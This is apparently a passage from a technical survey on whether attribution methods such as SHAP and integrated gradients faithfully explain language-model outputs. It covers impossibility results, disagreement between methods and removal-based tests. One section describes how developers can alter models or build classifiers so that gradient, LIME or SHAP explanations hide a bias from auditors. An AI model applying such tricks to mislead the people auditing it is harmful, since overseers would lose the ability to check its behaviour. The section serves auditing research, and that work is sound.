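In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed compared latents' attribution scores with the measured effects of changing those latents. They trained a small classifier (a probe) to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the latents of GPT-2 Small, then used SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient to score each latent's contribution to the probe's predictions. They also ablated or steered individual latents and measured the change in GPT-2's own tendency to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful".

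For a nonlinear probe, the attribution methods agreed with one another, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, much more than they agreed with the interventions. Over 116 latents, the size of the score correlated at 0.28 with the size of the steering effect for both SHAP and integrated gradients, and the sign of the score did not predict the direction of the effect. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right.

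They also made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits, adding a short clause with a sentiment word or deleting the only sentiment word. SHAP had to distinguish the latents that the edit had changed from randomly chosen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions. Its scores also correlated better with the measured effects of individual latents after insertions (0.54) than after deletions (0.25). The deletions did affect GPT-2, since its preference moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many latents by amounts too small to detect. Another possible reason for the weaker correlation is that ablating a latent has no effect if the deletion has already switched it off.

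These results are weaker evidence against the formulas than they appear. The interventions test GPT-2's behaviour, but the scores explain only the probe, which can rely on information in the latents that GPT-2 never uses. A perfectly faithful explanation of the probe could therefore fail the test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoided this mismatch by taking gradients of the model's own loss, and their latents did change the model's behaviour.

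## The case against general-purpose attributions

People usually want an attribution to answer another question, such as whether a lender's model would approve a loan if the applicant earned more, or whether a classifier relies on a name it should ignore. Sceptics argue that no single set of scores can answer all such questions, and that the most popular methods can fail on any one of them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give a medical example in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such scores do not, in general, support that conclusion.

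### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. To cover both, Bilodeau and colleagues let the baseline be a distribution $\mu$ of inputs, of which a single baseline is a special case. With $\Phi_j$ for the score of feature $j$ and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the baseline, completeness becomes

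$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

Linearity here means that if a model has no interactions between features, so that $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then feature $j$ must receive the score it would have if $f_j$ were the whole model.

The user wants to choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value and the other features stay fixed. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability $h(\Phi)$. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. For any complete and linear method and any rule $h$,

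$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Random guessing reaches the limit. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis at random 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

To prove this, take a model that depends on feature $j$ alone. Linearity and completeness fix its score at $f(x_j) - \mathbb{E} f(X_j)$. The average includes baseline inputs that lie farther than $\delta$ from $x_j$. Changing the model's output on those inputs changes the average, and can set the score to any number without affecting the model's behaviour near $x_j$. One can therefore build a model that rises near the input and another that falls there, with every score equal to zero in both. The user rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $h(0)$ in both cases. Specificity is then at most $1 - h(0)$ and sensitivity at most $h(0)$, so their sum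 is at most 1.

A model with one feature shows how this can mislead. Let $f(x) = 0.7x^2 - x$, let the input be $x = 1$, and let the baseline be $+\sqrt{0.6}$ or $-\sqrt{0.6}$ with equal probability. The output at the input is −0.3. Over the baseline, $x^2$ is always 0.6 and $x$ averages 0, so the average output is 0.42. With only one feature, completeness determines the score:

$$\Phi = -0.3 - 0.42 = -0.72, \qquad f'(1) = 1.4 - 1 = +0.4.$$

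A user who lowers $x$ because the score is negative would make the output fall. The score is still correct as a comparison, since the output is 0.72 below the baseline average. Other models of the form $ax^2 - x$ have the same problem. With this input and baseline, the score and the slope have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time if $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution.

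Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient can detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood. But how small depends on how sharply the model curves, which can't be determined from the gradient at one point.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends this weakness to a broader negative result. Suppose an auditor knows that a model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its output for one input. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that remain possible, measured by how well the set can fit random labels. If the class is all differentiable functions with bounded outputs, a gradient is never informative, because any such function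 can be bent in a tiny region around the input to have the required gradient without changing its values at other data points. SHAP is similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

Explanations become informative if the auditor also knows that the model is simple, for example that its gradients and curvature are small or that its trees are shallow. They also become informative if the provider guarantees that they hold throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods alone could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which they cite as establishing a right to an explanation. Their framework is for tabular data. An auditor of a language model knows more than that the model is differentiable, but it is difficult to turn that knowledge into a limit on the model's curvature.

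### The experiments and the advice

A proof about the worst model doesn't show that trained models resemble it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets, including ones on wine and credit approval, and three image datasets, but no text. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples per network. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example in which one feature varied by up to 10 per cent of its range. They checked whether the attribution scores correctly showed which direction of change would raise the output and whether the model was unusually sensitive to the feature.

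SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but none did much better than chance on images. The image results are hard to generalise because the test varied one pixel at a time, while the SHAP scores came from blocking out groups of pixels. The tabular results are stronger evidence because the networks were small, ordinary and mostly accurate. They show that the problem extends beyond specially constructed models, at least for questions about small changes to one feature.

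Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task precisely and then query the model directly. For example, a user can test whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray by randomly varying the watermark's pixels and checking whether the output changes. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a relevant effect over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach requires a small set of candidate features. A defender of attribution can reply that heat maps are useful for choosing those candidates, even if a direct test is needed to determine whether the model responds to them.

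### What the theorem means for text

The theorem assumes that a feature can vary continuously, as income can. Embeddings can too, so the theorem applies to integrated gradients for language models. The method's scores therefore cannot reliably show how the output responds to small changes in an embedding. Few people need to know how the output responds to such changes, because editing a text can't produce them. But Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete features with more than a few possible values, which would include text, since each position can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a different name would change a model's decision about a job applicant, but a score that compares the actual name with an empty baseline doesn't show how the model treats other names.

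Removing a whole word is a different case, because the word has only two states and one of them is the baseline. If the words don't interact, a complete and linear method gives each word exactly the effect of deleting it. When words interact, Shapley values have a similar problem. The score of −0.25 for "bad" in "not bad" is the average of its effect on its own, −2, and its effect after "not", +1.5. In another model with these two effects swapped, "bad" would also score −0.25. Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the first model's output by 1.5 but raises the second model's output by 2, so you can't tell from the score alone what deleting the word would do.

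| Question about a text | Is a Shapley or integrated gradients score enough? | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| How can the difference from this baseline be divided among the words? | Yes, by the method's own rule | None needed |
| What would deleting this sentence do? | Only if it doesn't interact with the others and the baseline is its absence | Delete it |
| Would another name change the answer? | No | Swap the names |
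| Does the model ignore this word? | No, because opposite effects can cancel to zero | Try several edits in several contexts |

The theorem does not cover leave-one-out or ContextCite, because their scores are not complete. Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of deleting part of the input, and CausalArmor, the defence for AI agents, uses it for that purpose. But neither leave-one-out nor ContextCite shows how the model would respond to a replacement that nobody has tried.

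Even completeness, a main reason for choosing Shapley values, is not guaranteed when a language model samples its answers at random. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the standard guarantees for Shapley values assume a deterministic model, and show that whether they hold for a language model depends on the implementation. Scoring the probability of one fixed response avoids this source of randomness.

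### Disagreement between methods

Engineers often run several attribution methods on the same output and often get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Almost all of the time, 22 of them used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. Almost none compared the scores themselves, because they knew the methods use different scales.

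Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on a recurrent network that sorts news into topics. For each pair of methods, they counted how many of the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, had the same position in both lists. For most pairs, this share was below 10 per cent. The measure is very strict, because two lists of the same 11 words would score zero if the only difference was that one moved the other's top word to last place. On rank correlation over all words, a more lenient measure, LIME had correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods, and Kernel SHAP mostly 0.2 to 0.4.

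Agreement is lower still for transformers. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on five datasets of film reviews and sentence pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the rank correlation that Jain and Wallace had used.

| Methods compared | Range of τ over the five datasets |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, which is based on it | 0.39 to 0.55 |
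| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.00 to 0.15 |

The problem has practical consequences for newer models too. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses attributions to rank several written explanations of the same answer, on 10,880 commonsense questions. LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation first only about 20 per cent of the time. Training a model to write explanations that match one method's scores did not make them match the other method's scores any better.

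The usual reply is that the methods measure different things. For example, leave-one-out and Shapley values give "bad" in "not bad" opposite signs, and both are right. Sarpong and Commey propose that before users call a disagreement real, they check that the methods explain the same target in the same input units, with the same baseline and the same definition of a missing feature. They also propose repeating each calculation with more samples or steps to rule out approximation error. A conflict is evidence against one of the methods only if it remains after these checks.

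This explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Neely and colleagues used a padding token as the baseline for both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Both methods try to divide the same difference in output among the same tokens, yet their rankings were almost unrelated. In this case at least, the rule for dividing the credit seems to matter as much as the question. Even where the reply is right, it supports the sceptics' main point, because a user who hasn't chosen a question has no basis for choosing between the answers.

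Other researchers try to reduce the disagreement. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) compares six methods on pairs of sentences and finds that they disagree less if the number of top words varies from sentence to sentence. Some conflicts therefore result from using a fixed number of words when fewer or more matter. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much they agree. This spares users some confusion, but it doesn't show that the shared answer is right. As Neely and colleagues argue, agreement with an established method is not a valid test of an explanation, because nobody has shown that the established method is correct.

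In the meantime, people choose between conflicting explanations on other grounds. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations of the same prediction, a third of the reasons participants gave for preferring one concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations, so people are most likely to reject a faithful explanation when it exposes an unexpected fault.

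### Manipulated attributions

A developer who wants to pass an audit may try to make attribution scores misleading. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, altered BERT models so that their gradients pointed to irrelevant words. The altered models made the same prediction as the originals 99 per cent of the time on sentiment and 98 per cent on whether one sentence follows from another. In the sentiment examples, the plain gradient ranked the first word of the sentence highest 8 per cent of the time before the change and more than 99 per cent afterwards. The researchers also hid the gender bias of a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians.

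Integrated gradients was much harder to manipulate. It ranked the first word highest in 2.2 per cent of sentiment examples for the original model and 2.8 per cent for the altered one, though the figure reached 48 per cent in another altered version. Wang and colleagues credit implementation invariance, since the original and altered models make nearly the same predictions. But plain gradients also have that property, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Completeness is a more likely reason, because it ties the scores to the model's outputs, which the alteration was designed to leave nearly unchanged.

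The alteration had changed how the output responds to tiny changes in the embeddings, and the gradients of the altered models described that response accurately. But they were misleading about how the models respond to words. An auditor could still find the bias by swapping "she" for "he" in the biographies and rerunning the model, because this test does not use gradients.

Removal methods have their own weakness, which is that a model can be designed to deceive them. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but look harmless when explained with LIME or Kernel SHAP. This works because both methods query the model on partly ablated inputs, which look different from real ones. Sarpong and Commey recommend restricting the queries to realistic inputs, and smoothing gradient scores so that small changes to an input alter them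 less easily. Generating realistic inputs usually takes a second model, which the auditor must also trust.

Other demonstrations change the input and leave the model alone. Researchers have found tiny changes to images that barely affect the prediction but transform the heat map. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that the usual tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs. If the network treats the two inputs differently, a faithful attribution should change too, and the test has exposed a weakness of the network rather than of the method. This objection doesn't address developers who alter a model to make its attributions misleading. That threat matters most to outside auditors and much less to engineers debugging their own models, which they have no reason to tamper with.

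### One input at a time

Even a perfectly faithful, tamper-proof attribution describes only the output it explains, so some critics doubt that attributions are much use. Suppose an attribution correctly shows that a classifier called a review positive because of the film's title. It doesn't show whether the classifier treats other titles the same way, or what it would do with a review that mentions two films. If a model misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears, and none of the examined texts contains that phrase, attribution scores for those texts can't reveal its effect. The critics add that an engineer could often learn as much by looking for patterns in a model's outputs on a set of test examples. They want attributions compared with this simpler method, a comparison few researchers have tried.

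Defenders can answer that some questions are about a single output. A person can find out which document led a model to state a wrong date, and a program can decide whether to block an agent's next action, without a theory of the model's behaviour elsewhere. For broader questions, attributions can suggest what to try next. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues showed people which tokens most affected a text classifier's output, which helped them edit examples until the classifier made a mistake. The edits tested each suggestion directly, so a misleading score wasted some time but didn't lead to a false conclusion. However, the process took a lot of human work and explored only texts close to the originals.

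## Can removal tests measure faithfulness?

Most papers that propose an attribution method test it by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes. A typical example is *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, which replaces a prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and treats a faster fall in the answer's probability as a sign of greater faithfulness. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the paper's method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets. Whether the method is therefore more faithful depends on what removal tests measure.

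### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

The two most common measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020 and that also contains human annotations of evidence. Let $f(x)$ be the target for a text of $L$ words, $x_{-k}$ the text without its $k$ highest-scoring words, and $x_{+k}$ the text with only those words. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, write the measures as

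$$\text{comp} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{-k})\big], \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{+k})\big].$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the output falls quickly as the top words are removed. Sufficiency is low if the top words alone bring the output close to its original value, so lower is better. A plot of $f(x_{-k})$ against $k$ is a deletion curve, and a plot of $f(x_{+k})$ is an insertion curve. Names vary between papers, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity", which is unrelated to the axiom of that name.

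Suppose the review with two words of praise also contains the neutral word "film". The target is 1 if "brilliant" or "superb" is present and 0 otherwise.

| Ranking | Output as words are removed | Comp. | Output as words are added | Suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant, superb, film | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
| brilliant, film, superb | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
| film, brilliant, superb | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

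Sufficiency doesn't distinguish the first two rankings, because "brilliant" is enough on its own. Comprehensiveness does distinguish them, because the output falls only when both words of praise are removed. But it gives the second and third rankings the same score, although the third ranks a useless word first.

Neither measure allows a fair comparison between models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that even perfect attributions score worse for a model that relies on more words. If one classifier's whole score of 1 comes from a single word of a four-word text, the correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.8, but if each word contributes 0.25 to another classifier's score, the correct ranking has a comprehensiveness of only 0.5. The best possible score also depends on how the words interact.

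### Circularity

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP measure the effects of removals, and so do these tests. Zhou and Shah proved that no method can beat leave-one-out on two simpler tests, because its scores are exactly the removal effects that those tests measure. One test checks whether removing the top word changes the predicted label, and the other correlates each word's score with the effect of removing that word alone. Gradient methods can benefit from similar circularity. Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations use completeness as a measure of faithfulness, and integrated gradients passes that test by construction.

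No existing method is guaranteed to score best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but a program can search for a word ranking that scores well on both. Zhou and Shah's search builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. They tested it on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, using film-review sentences that averaged 19 words.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
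|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

LIME and SHAP, which remove many words at once, come closest to the direct search. Leave-one-out, which removes one word at a time, does about as well as integrated gradients. The tests therefore favour methods that remove words in a similar way to the tests, rather than ablation methods in general.

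Zhou and Shah ask why, if comprehensiveness really defines a good explanation, we should not just search directly for the ranking that scores highest on it. Such a search could exploit quirks of the measure, but its rankings also did well on average on other removal measures and were competitive in tests where the experimenters knew the right answer. This is some evidence that removal tests measure more than similarity to removal methods. But Zhou and Shah also point out that for any method, one can invent a measure on which it scores best, such as closeness to its own scores, so they prefer to judge explanations by their usefulness.

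Despite the circularity, removing words is the right test if an attribution is meant to predict the effect of removing them. It is less convincing as a test of which words the model relied on in the original text, because the model may process a text with missing words differently.

### What models do with senseless text

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the least important words instead of the most important ones, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They cut one question about a paragraph on the inventor Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", down to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, so "did" scores better on the sufficiency measure than the whole question as an explanation of the answer.

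Feng and colleagues could cut questions about paragraphs to 2.3 words on average. When people answered the shortened questions, their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. People were also about as likely to prefer a question with random words removed as one shortened by the method.

Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, since the models had not been trained to be unsure about senseless text. When they trained the models further to be uncertain on such inputs, the average shortened question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Their experiments used models from before the transformer became standard, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current systems.

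Some of the strange results accurately describe the model. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", "Broncos" was the least important word, and the model gave the same answer without it. The low score is correct and reveals a fault in the model, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. The problem grows as more words are removed. In another question, removing one unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A deletion curve averages over many such steps, most of which use text very different from the text the attribution was meant to explain.

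In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues objected, as Sundararajan and colleagues had before them, that performance in a removal test may drop only because the altered input is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data). Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this argument fails for a single trained model, because replacing the words clearly caused the output to change.

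Their own objection is that the scores then depend on things that users don't expect an explanation to reflect. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. The model's output for that input depends largely on settings such as the random starting weights, so two models could learn the same thing about "good" and still give it different scores. People expect attributions to show what a model has learned from data, but these scores partly reflect how it responds to an input it was never trained on.

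The objection is weaker for larger input units. Unlike a sentence missing its verb, a prompt with nine retrieved documents instead of ten is still an ordinary input.

### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to mask the top-scoring words throughout the dataset, train a new model on what is left and measure its accuracy. If the words were important, accuracy should fall further than after masking random words. The new model was trained on masked texts, so they are no longer unusual for it.

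Redundancy undermines this test. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the attribution correctly ranks "great" first and that word is masked, a retrained model can still recognise the review as positive from "liked", so the attribution looks unfaithful. The paper's version of the test, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the scores for each retrained model before masking more words. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" first. The paper summarises the results as the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the method, divided by the area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked. A method no better than random scores 0, and one that immediately removes all useful information scores 100 per cent.

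The results for RoBERTa varied widely between tasks:

| Dataset | Gradient norm | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 25% | 17% | 35% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 51% | 41% | 57% |
| Questions on artificial stories, task 2 | 58% | 48% | 42% |
| Questions on artificial stories, task 3 | 34% | 22% | −28% |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method for all models and tasks. They also found a flaw in the test that may explain part of the negative score. The attributions explain the correct label, so the choice of which words to mask can reveal that label. If the program masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and the new model can learn this. This leak makes a method look less faithful than it is. Accuracy on the third story task did rise slightly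 partway through the masking.

A more basic limitation is that the test never examines the model being explained. Suppose a classifier relies on film titles, and retraining with the titles masked produces a second classifier that relies on adjectives. The second classifier's accuracy shows how much information the adjectives contain, not what the first classifier used. Training a new model at every step is also impractical for large language models.

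### Training models to accept masked words

One can train a single model to handle all removals instead of retraining after each one. Hase and colleagues did this by adding a copy of every training example with most of its words removed at random. This reduced accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Before this training, the method of removing words mattered a lot. Replacing them with zero vectors, for example, lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with a mask token. After the training, the difference between methods almost disappeared.

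The extra training also changed the results of removal tests. One comparison was between LIME and Anchors, a method that searches for a set of words that nearly always produces the same prediction. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, LIME had a worse sufficiency score than Anchors for ordinary models (20 against 12, where lower is better), but a better one for models trained on texts with missing words (27 against 31). So the ranking of two methods can depend on whether the model was trained on such texts.

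Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. They left half of each training batch intact and masked anywhere from none to all of the words in the other half. RoBERTa trained this way lost no accuracy on unmasked text across 16 datasets. They also compared the model's internal activations on the masked test texts with those on randomly masked ones. Using a statistical test, they found the test texts consistent with the training distribution, except in a few datasets when every word was masked.

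This makes the removals legitimate, but the test is still circular. On film-review sentences, using the same scale as Recursive ROAR, the gradient norm scored 40 per cent, integrated gradients 106, leave-one-out 171 and a direct search 187. (Scores above 100 are possible because methods with signed scores can push the model towards the wrong label.) Madsen and colleagues expected removal methods to score higher, because the training makes masking more reliable for both computing scores and testing them. On one set of artificial stories, however, integrated gradients and leave-one-out both scored 136.

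Their method applies to models like BERT, which learn to fill in masked words before any further training. Most chat models have never processed a mask token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, take the idea to its conclusion and make such training part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful, for a given family of changes to the input or the model's internal state, if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict the effect of each change to within a tolerance $\xi$:

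$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the measured change in the logit and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ the change that the scores imply. The second is validity, which means that training must have prepared the model for changes of that kind.

Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the second condition for masked words. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, so it learns from incomplete texts throughout training. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

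By this definition, zeroing the embeddings of an ordinary chat model can neither confirm nor refute an attribution. This strict standard would disqualify most published removal tests. Validity alone is not enough, however. Steerling-8B's input scores are leave-one-out scores computed with a mask, so they automatically match the effect of any single removal. But leave-one-out gives each of the two words of praise a score of zero, which would wrongly imply that removing both changes nothing. Such scores therefore fail on agreement if the family includes removing pairs.

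### Replacing words with fluent text

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and fill the gaps. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* averages over every token that could occupy the position, weighted by the probability the model assigns it there. This avoids a visible gap, but *Double Trouble* found that likely words can bring back the information that was meant to be removed. When Hase and colleagues averaged over plausible words in a similar way, accuracy on texts with random gaps was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best replacement.

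Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second language model, the editor, to change the classifier's label by rewriting the highest-scoring tokens. The editor may first rewrite the top 10 per cent of tokens, then 20, and so on up to 50. They consider an attribution more faithful when the editor needs to rewrite fewer tokens.

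They tested Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, in a version fine-tuned for each task and a general instruction-tuned version. They counted an altered sentence as unusual if the model found it more improbable than 99 per cent of normal sentences. For the instruction-tuned version, replacing words with a mask token made 93 to 99 per cent of the film-review sentences unusual, compared with 1 to 11 per cent for the editors. For the fine-tuned version, no replacement method made more than about 2 per cent unusual, but this may only mean that fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to odd text.

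With the fine-tuned model, the attribution methods ranked similarly whichever replacement was used. With the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors were close to one another. Published rankings based on deletion or masking may therefore not hold for chat models.

The gradient norm and leave-one-out performed best for the fine-tuned model. With one editor on film-review sentences, they needed about 32 and 33 per cent of the tokens, while integrated gradients and random choice both needed about 44. For the instruction-tuned model the differences were smaller, at 40, 41, 45 and 44 per cent in the same order, and on news articles no method consistently beat random choice. The methods are hard to distinguish when the averages are this close to the 50 per cent limit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps for integrated gradients, which may explain its weak results.

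Tests that rewrite the text fluently are also biased. An editor can replace "film" with "disaster" and make a review negative, even if "film" had no effect on the original prediction. The test therefore finds positions where a new word could change the output, which is close to what the gradient norm measures. As a result, it may favor methods based on sensitivity, much as removal tests favor methods based on removal.

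### Soft removals and their hidden bias

In 2024 Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed a gentler test that uses the scores as probabilities. If a token has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the test keeps its embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Let $\Delta P_{\text{keep}}$ be the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities and $\Delta P_0$ the change when every embedding is zero. The change is measured by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. A second run removes each token with probability $s_i$ and gives $\Delta P_{\text{remove}}$. The two measures are

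$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta P_0 - \Delta P_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta P_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta P_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta P_0}.$$

Soft-NS stands for normalised soft sufficiency and Soft-NC for normalised soft comprehensiveness. For both, higher is better.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that these measures favour any method with high average scores, because such a method keeps more of the text. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient methods kept only 18 to 21. Random scores also had a higher Soft-NS, 0.132 compared with 0.086 to 0.089, although they contain no information about the model.

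Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, with scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 for four tokens, the test would keep 29 per cent of the tokens on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The ranking stays the same, but the test now keeps 45 per cent on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. In the comprehensiveness test, $\pi$ sets how much to remove.

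They also introduced an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. For one attention layer, the score of token $i$ is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial o_c}\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit of the next token, $o$ the attention output at the last position, $v_i$ the value vector of token $i$, and $\lambda_i$ a rescaled measure of how well its key matches the query. The score estimates how much the information from token $i$ raises the logit, and the method adds up these scores over several layers. It took about 0.3 seconds per film review, compared with 45 for value zeroing.

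Huang and Chan compared nine sets of scores on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. These are the averages for the corrected measures:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: comp. | Llama 3.1 8B: suff. | Mistral 7B: comp. | Mistral 7B: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
| Plain gradient | 0.878 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.467 |
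| Input times gradient | 0.878 | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.467 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.460 |
| Value zeroing | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.516 | 0.463 |
| ReAGent, which uses a second model to replace words | 0.761 | 0.459 | 0.502 | 0.419 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.454 |

Every method beat random scores on sufficiency on average, but none was clearly best. Attention, value zeroing and ReAGent scored below random on comprehensiveness with Llama, as did the plain gradient and input times gradient with Mistral. Random scores had the best comprehensiveness of all nine on film-review sentences with Mistral. Results were similar for a quantized version of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, with DeepLIFT, input times gradient and integrated gradients below random on comprehensiveness.

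Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness for all three models, but its lead is weaker than it looks, partly because Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each model and dataset using the same measures they report. With Llama 8B, the lead also comes from a single dataset of yes/no questions, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 and the random baseline scored 1.89. Scores above 1 mean that removing some words changed the output more than removing all of them. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, compared with 0.57 for attention and value zeroing and 0.50 for the random baseline.

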